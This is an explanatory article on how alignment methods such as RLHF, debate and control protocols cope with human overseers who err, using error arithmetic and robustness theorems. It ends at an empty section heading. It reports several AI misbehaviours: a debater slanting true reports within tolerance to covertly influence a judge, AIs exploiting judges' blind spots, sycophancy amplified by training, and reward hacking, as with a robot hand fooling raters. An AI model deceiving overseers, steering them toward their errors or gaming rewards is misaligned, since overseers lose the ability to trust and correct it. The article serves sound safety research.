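# How AI Alignment Proposals Cope with Partly Unreliable Human Overseers

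## What does it mean for an overseer to fail by degrees?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend. Most approaches rely at some point on an overseer, a person or a model standing in for a person, whose judgments are used to train an AI system or check its work. Overseers make mistakes, and they are likely to make more as AI systems take on work that the overseers could not do alone. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let a weaker judge supervise a stronger system.

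Deployed AI systems also rely heavily on human judgment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues, which found that 74% of 86 deployed systems across 26 domains relied primarily on human evaluation. Human evaluators make mistakes, so it matters how wrong they can be, and in what way, before an alignment proposal stops working.

### Where the human sits in four proposals

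Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets its training signal from people. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of an AI's behaviour and asked which they preferred. The contractors saw less than 1% of what the AI did. The researchers fitted a reward model to the answers to predict how people would rate new behaviour, then trained the AI to score well on it.

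In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two AIs answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so a judge who could not have found the answer alone could still rule correctly on the last point in dispute.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a version of recursive reward modeling in which people train a first AI from their own feedback. That AI helps them evaluate a second, the second helps them evaluate a third, and so on. For example, someone training an AI to write novels might have other AIs summarise the plot and check the grammar. The person gives feedback at every level but does a smaller share of the evaluation each time.

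A control protocol is a set of rules for using an AI that may be working against its operators. Automated filters sort the AI's work first. According to *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a person will probably have to confirm any costly action based on their results. This person, called an auditor, has to spot sabotage in work that is nearly all fine.

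### All-or-nothing and graded failure

The simplest way to reason about an overseer is to assume all-or-nothing failure, meaning that the overseer is either fully reliable or useless. In their central theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that makes no mistakes, and show that debate can then solve problems far beyond what the algorithm could solve alone. They infer from this that there is "some threshold of judge performance" above which only the AIs' abilities limit debate. They leave it to experiments to determine whether people meet that threshold, and to test some remedies in case people do not.

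Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that debate, recursive reward modeling and the closely related iterated amplification all assume that a single human can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. But on hard questions of research judgment, experts disagree about the subtasks as well.

The same assumption appears in practical safety arguments. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting, to show that its models were unable to scheme. One premise was that oversight of AI systems inside the company would be at least as strong and effective as oversight of human employees. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes the objection that DeepMind asserted this baseline but never demonstrated it. The paper cites the CrowdStrike outage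 and the failures at Knight Capital and Société Générale as examples of severe harm under ordinary oversight. A premise of that form either holds or does not, so it can't be used to work out what follows if oversight works nine times in ten.

When an overseer fails by degrees, its error has a size, and what matters is how much harm an error of that size can do. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), for example, aims to show that an AI trained by debate errs in at most a small fraction of cases, and separately that its surroundings can tolerate that many errors. The argument requires only that the human judges' systematic error be bounded, though the paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows how low the bound must be.

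An overseer who fails only by degrees can still be dangerous. A judge who is wrong on 1% of questions can be more dangerous than one who is wrong on 20%, depending on which questions each gets wrong and who chooses the questions.

### Ways to measure an overseer's error

The most common measure is the error fraction ε, the share of questions drawn from a stated distribution that the overseer gets wrong. Its value depends on that distribution. For example, a code reviewer who misses 2% of the flaws in ordinary software and half of those in cryptographic software has no single error fraction until someone specifies the mix of software.

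Counting an overseer's errors ignores how large they are. A rater who scores every answer one point too low is wrong every time but may do no harm, since the ranking stays the same. For scores, the natural measure is the largest gap between the score the overseer gives an answer and the score it deserves.

An overseer's errors can also be random or systematic. Random error varies independently from one judgment to the next and shrinks when judgments are averaged. Christiano and colleagues allowed for it in their reward model by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, reasoning that people have some constant chance of a slip even when one clip is plainly better. Systematic error recurs in the same direction on the same kind of question, however often anyone asks. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training and worry only about systematic ones.

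Judges can each have a systematic error without sharing it. Suppose one rater always favours long answers and another always favours short ones. Across a large and varied pool, such preferences roughly cancel, and the pool behaves as if the errors were random. Shared errors do not cancel, and people can share them without speaking to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists common causes that push separate voters the same way, including shared evidence, concepts and methods, and even noise or heat in the room. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light. Polling more physicists in 1880 would not have corrected the error. Replacing people with AI judges may make the problem worse, because copies of one model also share weights and training data.

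Errors can also change over time, so a reviewer who tested well in the morning may be less reliable by late afternoon. An organisation's oversight can also loosen over months, and the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case objected that the oversight it assumed was not stable.

Finally, an AI may be able to steer questions towards the judge's errors. The first debate experiment illustrates this on a small scale. Irving and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels, then had it judge debates between two AI players, who argued for different digits and took turns revealing pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time on randomly chosen pixels, and 88.9% of the time with debate when the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance. Debate therefore removed nearly three quarters of the errors. The judge's original errors were scattered fairly randomly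 over the digits, but the lies that still succeeded in debate clustered on eights and nines, where a five could pass for an eight and a four for a nine.

This can happen without any AI intending it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval has the same effect, because the mistakes that survive training are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

These measures separate failings that people tend to lump together as human fallibility. Bias is systematic, often shared and fairly steady. It may be small on any one question, but an AI can learn it because it is steady. Fatigue is mainly a change over time. Some of the errors it causes are random, as when a tired reader skips a line, but they become systematic if tired reviewers start approving whatever comes next, and shared if the reviewers all face the same dull material. UK AISI lists sustained attention to rare failures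 as an open problem for control.

Partial deception is harder to classify because the judge's verdict can still be correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a debater who wins honestly but chooses which true things to present, and how to frame them, for another purpose. In their mathematical model, one AI reports a long series of probabilities. When the other AI objects, the judge rules against a report only if it is off by more than a set tolerance, so an AI that slants each report within the tolerance still wins. Over many rounds, the transcript can carry a growing amount of information about a matter the judge was never asked to decide. The result is a proof of concept, because they measure information in the transcript and not what a real person comes to believe. Still, it shows that the error fraction on the question asked can be zero while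 an AI is trying to influence the judge about something else, because the tolerance that allows for honest noise also allows a deliberate slant.

### Five reviewers and one blind spot

Some arithmetic shows why the difference between independent and shared error matters so much. Suppose five reviewers each judge wrongly 10% of the time, independently, and the majority decides. The majority is wrong only if at least three of them are:

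10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.0086

That is about 0.9%, less than a tenth of any one reviewer's error rate. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result in 1785. If voters are independent and each is more likely right than wrong, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as more voters join.

The five reviewers might instead share a blind spot, a kind of question that makes up 5% of the total and that all of them get wrong. If they also err independently on about 5.3% of the other questions, each reviewer's overall error rate stays at 10%. Testing any single reviewer would still show 10%, but the majority would be wrong much more often than before.

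| Reviewers | Majority error, all errors independent | Majority error, shared blind spot on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

The right-hand column never falls below 5%, however many reviewers there are. With eleven reviewers, the two pools differ by a factor of more than 150, and no one could tell this from the individual scores.

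A partial blind spot can also make a majority less reliable than a single reviewer. On a kind of question that each reviewer gets wrong 60% of the time, a majority of five is wrong 68% of the time, and adding reviewers makes it worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that votes look independent only once one holds fixed everything that influences the voters in common, such as a misleading witness. But when those shared influences are misleading, the voters are more often wrong than right. The encyclopedia concludes that even enormous groups are not infallible.

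Majority voting is a standard suggestion for repairing weak oversight. Irving and colleagues list it first among their remedies for poor judges, and Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, suggest asking several people, or rephrasing the question, so that a result depends less on any one answer. These methods help with the random part of the error. Rephrasing may also help a little with the blind spot, if the blind spot depends on the wording.

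### What a guarantee promises

Some oversight proposals include theorems. Most of these theorems borrow from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier. The theorems model human judgment as a human oracle, a black box that answers questions, without describing how it reaches its answers.

A guarantee of this sort has two halves. Completeness means that true claims can be made to win, and soundness means that false claims cannot. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) states both for a debate between Alice, who defends a claim, and Bob, who attacks it. If the claim is true, Alice can win by arguing honestly, whatever Bob does. If it is false, Bob can win with overwhelming probability by following the rules, whatever Alice does. A judge's errors can damage either half, so the direction of a bias matters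 as well as its size. An overly suspicious judge rejects sound steps, which weakens completeness and wastes good work. An overly trusting judge weakens soundness, which is usually the worse loss for safety.

Guarantees also differ in which questions they cover. An average-case guarantee of correct results covers most questions from some distribution, while a worst-case guarantee covers every question. Li and colleagues contrast their protocol, which has a worst-case guarantee, with the earlier prover-estimator debate, which makes the debaters honest on all but a small fraction of questions. Their guarantee doesn't extend to unreliable judges, however, because the proof takes the oracle's answers as given. If people are wrong about the final sub-claim, the theorem doesn't guarantee a correct result.

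How much the difference matters depends on the stakes. An AI that errs once in a thousand actions will err about ten times in ten thousand, and if a single bad action could be catastrophic, a low average error rate gives little assurance of safety. Buhl and colleagues restrict their argument to a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Their example is a research assistant working in a sealed-off data centre. They assume that each remaining error in this setting has the worst possible outcome.

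The last distinction is how a guarantee changes as the overseer gets worse. Some guarantees degrade smoothly. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) analyses a system that penalises an AI's action according to how far several overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for a reference action. If each overseer's scores are off by a limited amount, and these limits add up to σ, then the total penalty is off by at most 2σ, because it compares two scores per overseer. Halving σ therefore halves the bound. The bound holds whether the errors are random or all lean the same way, which makes it more robust than any guarantee that relies on averaging. Large enough errors can still remove the protection. If the least-penalised harmful action ought to receive a penalty of 10, it will still receive at least 6 when σ = 2, but may receive none when σ = 5.

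Other guarantees hold in full up to a threshold and then stop. Chen and colleagues call a computation robust if its output stays the same when up to some small fraction of the human answers feeding into it are wrong, no matter which ones. If more answers are wrong, the output may still be right, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The threshold depends as much on the argument as on the judge. Li and colleagues imagine a claim that stands if a majority of 99 published papers support it. If 50 do, one misjudged paper overturns the conclusion. If 66 do, it takes 17. A reviewer with the same error rate in both cases could be reliable enough for the second claim but not the first.

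## Can an AI trained on human ratings tolerate some wrong ratings?

RLHF can tolerate many wrong ratings when the errors are random, but far fewer can distort its results when the errors are in the same direction. This is because of how RLHF converts ratings into a reward.

### From choices to a reward

Raters usually choose between two answers. Most versions of RLHF interpret these choices through the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a reward r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

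P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A and B have equal rewards, the probability P that a rater chooses A is 50%. If A's reward is 1 higher, P is 73%, and if it is 3 higher, P is 95%. The reward gap equals the log-odds of choosing A, which is the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P). If 80% of raters prefer A, its reward is therefore ln 4 ≈ 1.39 higher than B's.

The model assumes that raters sometimes pick the worse answer, and it relies on these mistakes to estimate how much better one answer is than another. If everyone always picked the better answer, the ratings would show only the order of the answers.

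Developers fit a reward model by searching for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable. They then train the AI to earn high rewards from that model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the AI's earlier behaviour. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes this two-step procedure as the standard approach for language models. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, merges the two steps by fitting the AI to the raters' choices directly. It measures an answer's reward by how much more likely the trained AI is to give that answer than the original AI was. Both methods carry mistakes in the ratings into the AI's behaviour.

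### Errors at random

Suppose every rating has the same probability η of coming out the wrong way round, whatever the answers are. The share of ratings that favour A is then

(1 − η)P + η(1 − P) = η + (1 − 2η)P

If raters prefer answer A 80% of the time (P = 0.8) and 10% of their ratings are flipped at random (η = 0.1), A still wins 74% of the recorded comparisons. In general, flips multiply the distance from an even split by 1 − 2η. That factor is positive as long as η is below one half, so flips shrink the gap between the two answers without changing their order.

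In this example the reward gap falls from 1.39 to 1.05, and larger gaps shrink more. If raters slip 10% of the time, at most 90% of their ratings can favor the better answer, so a direct comparison can't show a gap above ln 9 ≈ 2.2, even between an excellent answer and a disastrous one. An AI trained on such ratings could rank every answer correctly and still underestimate how bad the worst ones are.

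Random flips also increase the number of ratings needed to tell two close answers apart, by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the flip rate. The factor is 1.6 at a 10% flip rate, 6 at 30% and 100 at 45%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that the scaling trend seen with noiseless labels persisted, with a slightly looser fit, in an experiment with 300,000 comparisons where Bradley-Terry noise had changed 33.6% of the labels. The paper's theory predicts the same trend for noisy labels, but only with more comparisons.

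Developers who know the flip rate can correct for it. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed a corrected training loss, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes as

[(1 − η) · L(chosen, rejected) − η · L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2η)

Here L is the ordinary DPO loss, and the second term subtracts the expected contribution of the flipped labels. According to the guide, most real flip rates are between 5% and 20%. At a flip rate of 50%, the denominator is zero and the labels contain no information.

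Developers can convert some biases into random flips. Suppose raters favour whichever answer they see first, so they wrongly reject the better answer 5% of the time when it comes first and 25% of the time when it comes second. If developers randomise the order, the bias is equally likely to help either answer, and the result is a random flip rate of 15%. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) contains a formal version of this argument and a class of loss functions whose guarantee holds for any flip rate below one half.

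In practice, even randomly flipped labels noticeably harm standard DPO. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 20,000 comparisons, some with randomly flipped labels. Their method, RW-DPO, gives each label a weight between 0 and 1, with lower weights for labels that the partly trained AI contradicts. The table shows how often a separate reward model preferred each AI's answers to those of an AI trained with standard DPO on the original labels.

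| Labels flipped | Standard DPO | DPO corrected for the known flip rate | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | – | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO relies more on the pattern in most of the labels than on any single label that breaks it. This works well when the wrong labels have no pattern of their own.

### Errors that lean one way

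Suppose raters' preference for length adds 0.5 to the log-odds that they choose the longer answer in any pair. If the shorter answer is truly better by 0.3 on the same scale, the longer answer's log-odds are 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so raters choose it about 55% of the time. Unbiased raters would choose it about 43% of the time.

Collecting more ratings makes this worse, as it does with a blind spot that most reviewers share. A majority of 101 ratings favours the wrong answer about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 does so about 99.9% of the time. Randomising the order of the answers doesn't help either, because an answer is the same length wherever it appears.

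The bias changed only about 12% of the ratings on this pair. If the same share had flipped at random, support for the longer answer would have risen from 43% to 44%, and random flips of fewer than half the ratings could not have raised it above 50%.

Despite the bias, a shorter answer that is better by more than 0.5 still scores higher. The bias therefore reverses the order only of pairs that are fairly close in quality, at least before an AI starts optimising against the reward.

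Luo and colleagues describe the same contrast geometrically. Suppose an answer's reward is a weighted sum of features such as accuracy, politeness and length, so that the weights define a direction in the space of features. When the features are spread symmetrically, random flips shrink the fitted weights but do not change their direction. But if the labels are wrong on exactly the comparisons where a rival set of weights would disagree with the true one, the ratings look like those of people who hold the rival preferences, and DPO moves towards those preferences. If the features are spread evenly over a ball, such wrong labels on 10% of comparisons can turn the direction by 18 degrees.

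RW-DPO has the same problem. If it starts near the rival direction, it stays there, because it then treats the correct labels as unreliable. In simulations with flip rates from 10% to 40%, standard DPO's error in direction was about 50% larger when the flips depended on a feature than when they were random, though the features were also skewed in that test. Correcting for the overall flip rate made the size of the fitted reward more accurate but barely changed the error in direction. RW-DPO reduced that error only slightly, from 0.591 to 0.566.

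### Guarantees against errors of any kind

Real raters rarely fit either example. Many theorists therefore assume only a limit on how many ratings are wrong, and nothing about which ones. In the statistician Peter Huber's contamination model, a share 1 − ε of the data comes from the process being studied, and the remaining share ε can come from anywhere.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2024) uses a harsher version under the same name. An attacker inspects all N comparisons and then alters up to εN of them, changing the ratings, the recorded behaviour or both. A guarantee against this attacker is useful even if no such attacker exists, because it also covers raters who are tired, biased or misled by an AI, provided that they spoil no more than εN comparisons.

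No method can remove all the harm done by an attacker who can change some of the ratings. Suppose 51% of raters prefer A to B, and the attacker can change 1% of the ratings. The attacker can then make the data show an exact tie, and could do the same if only 49% preferred A. No method could tell these two cases apart from the ratings alone, even with a billion of them. Theorists therefore try to bound the remaining harm as a function of ε, the fraction of ratings the attacker can change.

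Mandal and colleagues first fit a reward to the 1 − ε share of comparisons it explains best, ignoring the rest. When the data are patchy, they also keep a range of other rewards that fit nearly as well, and choose behaviour that does well even under an unfavourable reward from that range. They assume that tasks last H steps, and that both rewards and the way situations change from step to step are linear functions of d known features. They measure loss as how much less true reward the chosen behaviour earns than the best behaviour would.

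How much loss remains depends on data coverage, meaning how well the comparisons span the things an AI might do. Under uniform coverage, the comparisons vary by at least some amount ξ in every direction of the feature space. With enough data, the loss is then at most of order

(H³ + √(Hd)) / ξ · ε^(1 − o(1))

The exponent is slightly below 1 and approaches 1 as ε shrinks, so halving the share of bad comparisons roughly halves the bound.

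Uniform coverage is a demanding assumption, since people rarely rate examples of everything an AI could do. A weaker one is a low relative condition number. This requires the data to vary enough only in the directions that matter for comparing good behaviour with a reference. A constant α measures how thin the coverage in those directions is. The bound becomes, up to logarithmic factors,

H²dκ√(αε) + H^(5/4) d^(3/4) (αε)^(1/4)

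where κ is a constant from the Bradley-Terry curve. For small ε the fourth root dominates. Halving that term requires one sixteenth as many bad comparisons. Under a third condition, which concerns how well the data cover the average features of good behaviour, the bound depends on √ε.

These formulas are more useful for showing how the loss scales than for estimating how large it will be. In a task with ten steps and 100 features, the largest possible total reward is 100. If 1% of comparisons are corrupted and every constant that the formula leaves open is set to one, the √ε bound allows a loss of 10,000.

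Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, improved the fourth root to a square root, for the easier case where an attacker can change ratings but not the recorded behaviour. They assume a linear reward for RLHF and a corresponding form of policy, meaning the AI's rule for choosing answers, for DPO. They also allow for random flips, which a developer might add deliberately so that no single rating reveals what a rater thinks. If we keep ε for the corrupted share, n for the number of ratings and η for the flip rate, their bound has two main parts, up to factors for coverage:

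√ε / γ + c√(d/n) / γ, where c = 1/(1 − 2η)

Random flips affect only the second part, which goes to zero as ratings accumulate. More ratings do not shrink the first part, which is set by corruption. Under uniform coverage, the first part improves to ε/(γξ), and Zhou and colleagues conjecture that no method can improve on this dependence on ε.

γ shrinks quickly as rewards spread out. If reward gaps can be as large as 5, 1/γ is about 150. With gaps that wide, raters agree almost unanimously, and a tiny change in their votes can correspond to a large change in reward. Zhou and colleagues found that an earlier version of the uniform-coverage theorem by Mandal and colleagues was missing this factor because of a reversed inequality. The July 2026 version contains a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the features.

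The bound also depends on the order of the errors. If corruption comes before the random flips, the bound above applies. If the flips come first, the part due to corruption also grows by the factor c, which is 2.5 at a flip rate of 30%. This happens because the correction for random flips magnifies the effect of every label, including the corrupted ones.

Zhou and colleagues also found that when RLHF uses a cautious estimate of the reward, the ratings need to cover only the behaviour one hopes to match. Standard DPO has no such safeguard, and its ratings need to cover every policy that training might produce.

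### When bad ratings become rarer as data grow

Another group of theorems does promise that the loss goes to zero, on the condition that bad ratings make up a shrinking share of the data. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, proposed a method called R3M, which adds a separate offset δ for each rating to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(chosen answer beats rejected answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected + δ))

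A rating with a large offset can contradict the reward model without changing it much. The method adds a penalty of λ for each unit of offset to keep most offsets at zero. When λ = 0.7, for instance, a rating gets an offset only if the reward model scores the chosen answer at least 0.85 below the rejected one.

Their theorem covers one-step tasks with a finite list of situations and answers, and assumes that rewards and offsets are bounded. If s of n ratings are bad, the squared error of the learned reward is at most a constant times

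s/n + (number of situation–answer pairs)/n

The second term is the usual error from having limited data. The first vanishes only if s grows more slowly than n. If s grows like the square root of n, then 10,000 ratings contain 100 bad ones and a million contain 1,000, so the bad share falls from 1% to 0.1%. If 1% of ratings are bad at every scale, the first term stays at 0.01 and the result no longer shows that R3M finds the true reward. The theorem also covers error only on the kinds of comparison in the dataset, and does not directly establish how well an AI trained on the reward will behave.

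A constant share of bad ratings seems the more realistic case, because raters who misunderstand the instructions on the first thousand comparisons will probably misunderstand them on the next thousand. R3M may still help in practice. In simulated robot tasks, Bukharin and colleagues used artificial raters, including short-sighted ones that gave too much weight to the end of each clip. R3M beat standard RLHF on all three tasks with every type of rater. The short-sighted raters had a steady bias, so this is some evidence that R3M can reduce such errors even where the theorem doesn't guarantee that it removes them.

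Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*, extended the approach from the reward to the behaviour of the trained AI. They first corrected the R3M formula, under which the probabilities of the two possible ratings did not add up to one. Their method, DPO-COV, combines the offsets with a cautious treatment of unfamiliar answers, to limit overoptimization (high predicted reward with low actual quality), and a penalty for length. The theorem for ratings collected in advance requires that the true reward belong to a known class of bounded rewards, and that the data cover both the best policy and the answers that raters prefer. The loss is at most

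(G² + 1)(3 + e^R) · √[(T + 5 log(M/δ)) / N]

where G measures how thin the coverage is, R is the range of the reward, T is the total size of the offsets over all N ratings, M is roughly the number of distinct candidate rewards, and δ is here the probability that the bound fails.

This guarantee depends on the size of the errors as well as their number, so a thousand small errors may do no more harm than a few large ones. The loss goes to zero if T, the total size of the errors, grows more slowly than N, the number of rated pairs. But if raters are biased by 0.5 on every pair, T is N/2. For a reward that ranges from 0 to 1, the bound then never falls below about 4, which is useless because the loss can't exceed 1.

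The length penalty could solve this problem, but only if somebody knows that raters favour length, and by how much. In the earlier example, subtracting 0.5 from the score of every longer answer would undo the bias. DPO-COV takes the size of the penalty as a setting. The theorem measures success with that penalty included, and doesn't show that the method can discover an unknown bias. In a test on a public dataset of about 7,000 comparisons, the full method won 7.6% of contests against a much stronger GPT-4 model, after an adjustment for length, while standard DPO won 6.3%.

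### Results from 2026

The theorem for RW-DPO shows that the error in the reward's direction goes to zero even when a constant share of labels is flipped, but only under strict conditions. The reward must be linear, and the fit must start in nearly the right direction, which a steady bias can prevent. Reward gaps must also grow faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so that almost every comparison becomes clear-cut.

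The last condition reflects a limit on how much anyone can learn from one rating. Suppose someone knows the true rewards of two answers and must judge whether the label on that pair was reversed, with both possibilities equally likely beforehand. Luo and colleagues show that if the rewards differ by 1, even this person would be wrong 27% of the time, because unbiased raters often choose the worse of two close answers. Identifying every reversed label among 20,000 comparisons would require reward gaps of around 10, and raters almost never disagree about such pairs.

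*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a defense against an attacker who may flip any K of N preference labels. For the simple class of policies the paper studies, flipping a pair's label changes the pair's effect on each training update by a fixed amount, which developers can calculate in advance. The method removes the K pairs whose flips could do the most damage, whether or not anyone has flipped them.

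When K is 1% of N, each update differs from the one standard DPO would make on clean labels by at most about 0.06β, where β is a DPO setting. The final parameters differ by at most that amount divided by the curvature of the training objective. This curvature can be very small, which makes the bound large. The method also discards useful comparisons, even when no label is wrong.

| Result | Form of reward or policy | Data coverage | What remains as ratings accumulate |
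|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues, uniform coverage | Linear reward, many steps | Every direction | Floor near ε |
| Mandal and colleagues, low relative condition number | Linear reward, many steps | Directions that matter for good behaviour | Floor near ε^(1/4) |
| Zhou and colleagues | Linear reward, or matching DPO policy | One good policy for RLHF, all policies for DPO | Floor near √ε; zero for random flips at a known rate |
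| Bukharin and colleagues | Bounded reward, one step, finite list of answers | None, but error counts only on the kinds of comparison in the data | Zero if the bad share vanishes |
| Chen, Li and colleagues | Bounded reward from a known class | Best policy and preferred answers | Zero if total offset grows more slowly than the data |
| Luo and colleagues | Linear reward with ever larger gaps | Features vary in every direction | Zero error in direction, given a good start |
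| Yang and colleagues | Log-linear policy | Remaining pairs vary in every trained direction | Floor near K/N, relative to DPO on clean labels |

The results that allow a constant share of bad ratings cover the raters who prefer longer answers. A lean of 0.5 in the log-odds changes at most about 12% of their ratings on average, whichever pairs they compare, so it counts as contamination with ε ≈ 0.12. But √ε is then about 0.35 and the fourth root about 0.59, and the bounds also include large constants, so the theorems allow almost any outcome.

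A direct calculation gives a much better answer for this particular bias. If the learned reward is correct except that it overrates some answers by up to 0.5, then the answer with the highest learned reward is at most 0.5 worse than the best one. This holds for any amount of data and doesn't assume an attacker, but the bias must stay within 0.5 on every answer the AI could give, including answers unlike any the raters saw.

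## Why can a small, steady bias do more harm once an AI optimises against it?

Neural networks can learn well from mostly mislabelled data. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits from a dataset with 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. Only 11 labels in 101 were right, barely more than guessing would give, yet the best network recognised 91% of new digits. In another test, digits were more often mislabelled as ones that look similar. This made little difference as long as the right label stayed slightly more common than any wrong one. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a similar result for errors spread evenly across the wrong categories. With ten categories, certain networks approach the best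 possible accuracy as data grow, provided fewer than nine labels in ten are wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argues that a few flawed ratings can do more than slightly reduce an AI's performance. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he writes that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". An AI that predicts ratings well will predict these errors too, because they are part of the pattern. If it then looks for whatever earns the highest rating, it will tend to find things that people overrate. Yudkowsky thinks that a powerful enough AI doing this would kill its operators.

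Both arguments are partly right. Rolnick and colleagues let the wrong label depend on the correct digit but never on the particular image, and they assumed that nobody chose the errors. Human mistakes often depend on the particular case. In a 2017 experiment at OpenAI, for example, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball, which made raters think it was grasping the ball. The label-noise studies also measured average accuracy on ordinary images, but RLHF trains an AI to produce whatever scores well, so the accuracy of the highest scores matters most.

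Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on how hard the AI searches. Today's language models get most of their abilities from predicting text, and RLHF adjusts them afterwards, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. This is much weaker optimisation than an unlimited search for the highest rating, so the disagreement is largely about how fast the harm grows as optimisation gets stronger.

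### Picking the best of many answers

The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n, in which an AI writes n answers and a developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose no answer deserves top marks, but raters give them to 1% of answers. The chance that at least one of n answers gets top marks is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for ten answers, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. The raters' average error rate is 1% throughout, so it is a poor guide to whether they rated the developer's chosen answer correctly.

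The problem is less severe when good answers also earn top marks. If the developer picks at random among the top-marked answers, the chance of picking a mistake is no higher than the share of mistakes among them.

| Answers that deserve top marks | Mistakes among top-marked answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

The same 1% error rate is therefore nearly harmless on easy tasks but disastrous on hard ones, where good answers are rare. People also have the most to gain from an AI's help on hard tasks.

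If the errors were random slips, rating each answer twice and requiring top marks both times would cut the 63% chance of error when picking the best of 100 answers to about 1%. A second rating would not catch steady errors, because they would recur.

RLHF changes an AI's behaviour more gradually, but the effect is similar. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies the tendency of AIs to agree with a user's mistaken belief. It starts from the standard result that ideal RLHF multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), up to a constant, where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose half of an AI's answers agree with a user's mistake, and a bias among raters adds 0.5 to the reward of those answers, which otherwise earn the same reward as the rest. With the bias fixed at 0.5, the trained AI agrees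 62% of the time if β = 1, 88% if β = 4 and 99% if β = 10.

To see how common such biases are, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n selection made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others. Optimisation strengthened whichever tendency the reward model already favoured, so it helped where correcting replies scored higher on average.

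Many real tasks mix both effects, so optimisation helps at first and harms later. Researchers call the harmful part reward overoptimisation. In *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained an AI to summarise posts and varied the penalty for drifting from its starting behaviour. As they loosened the penalty, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's opinion of the summaries rose and then fell. The most heavily optimised summaries contained strings of question marks and the phrase "pls halp".

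*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for best-of-n and a closely related method, true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. A developer who can measure true quality can therefore look for the peak and stop there, but one who relies on the same biased raters may not see a peak.

A separate safety check may not prevent the problem. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) analyses a system that discards answers that a learned safety model rejects, then picks the highest-scoring one left. The safety model wrongly accepts some unsafe answers. If those answers tend to score well, picking the highest scorer makes them more common in the final output than among the accepted answers.

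### Rare errors and small errors

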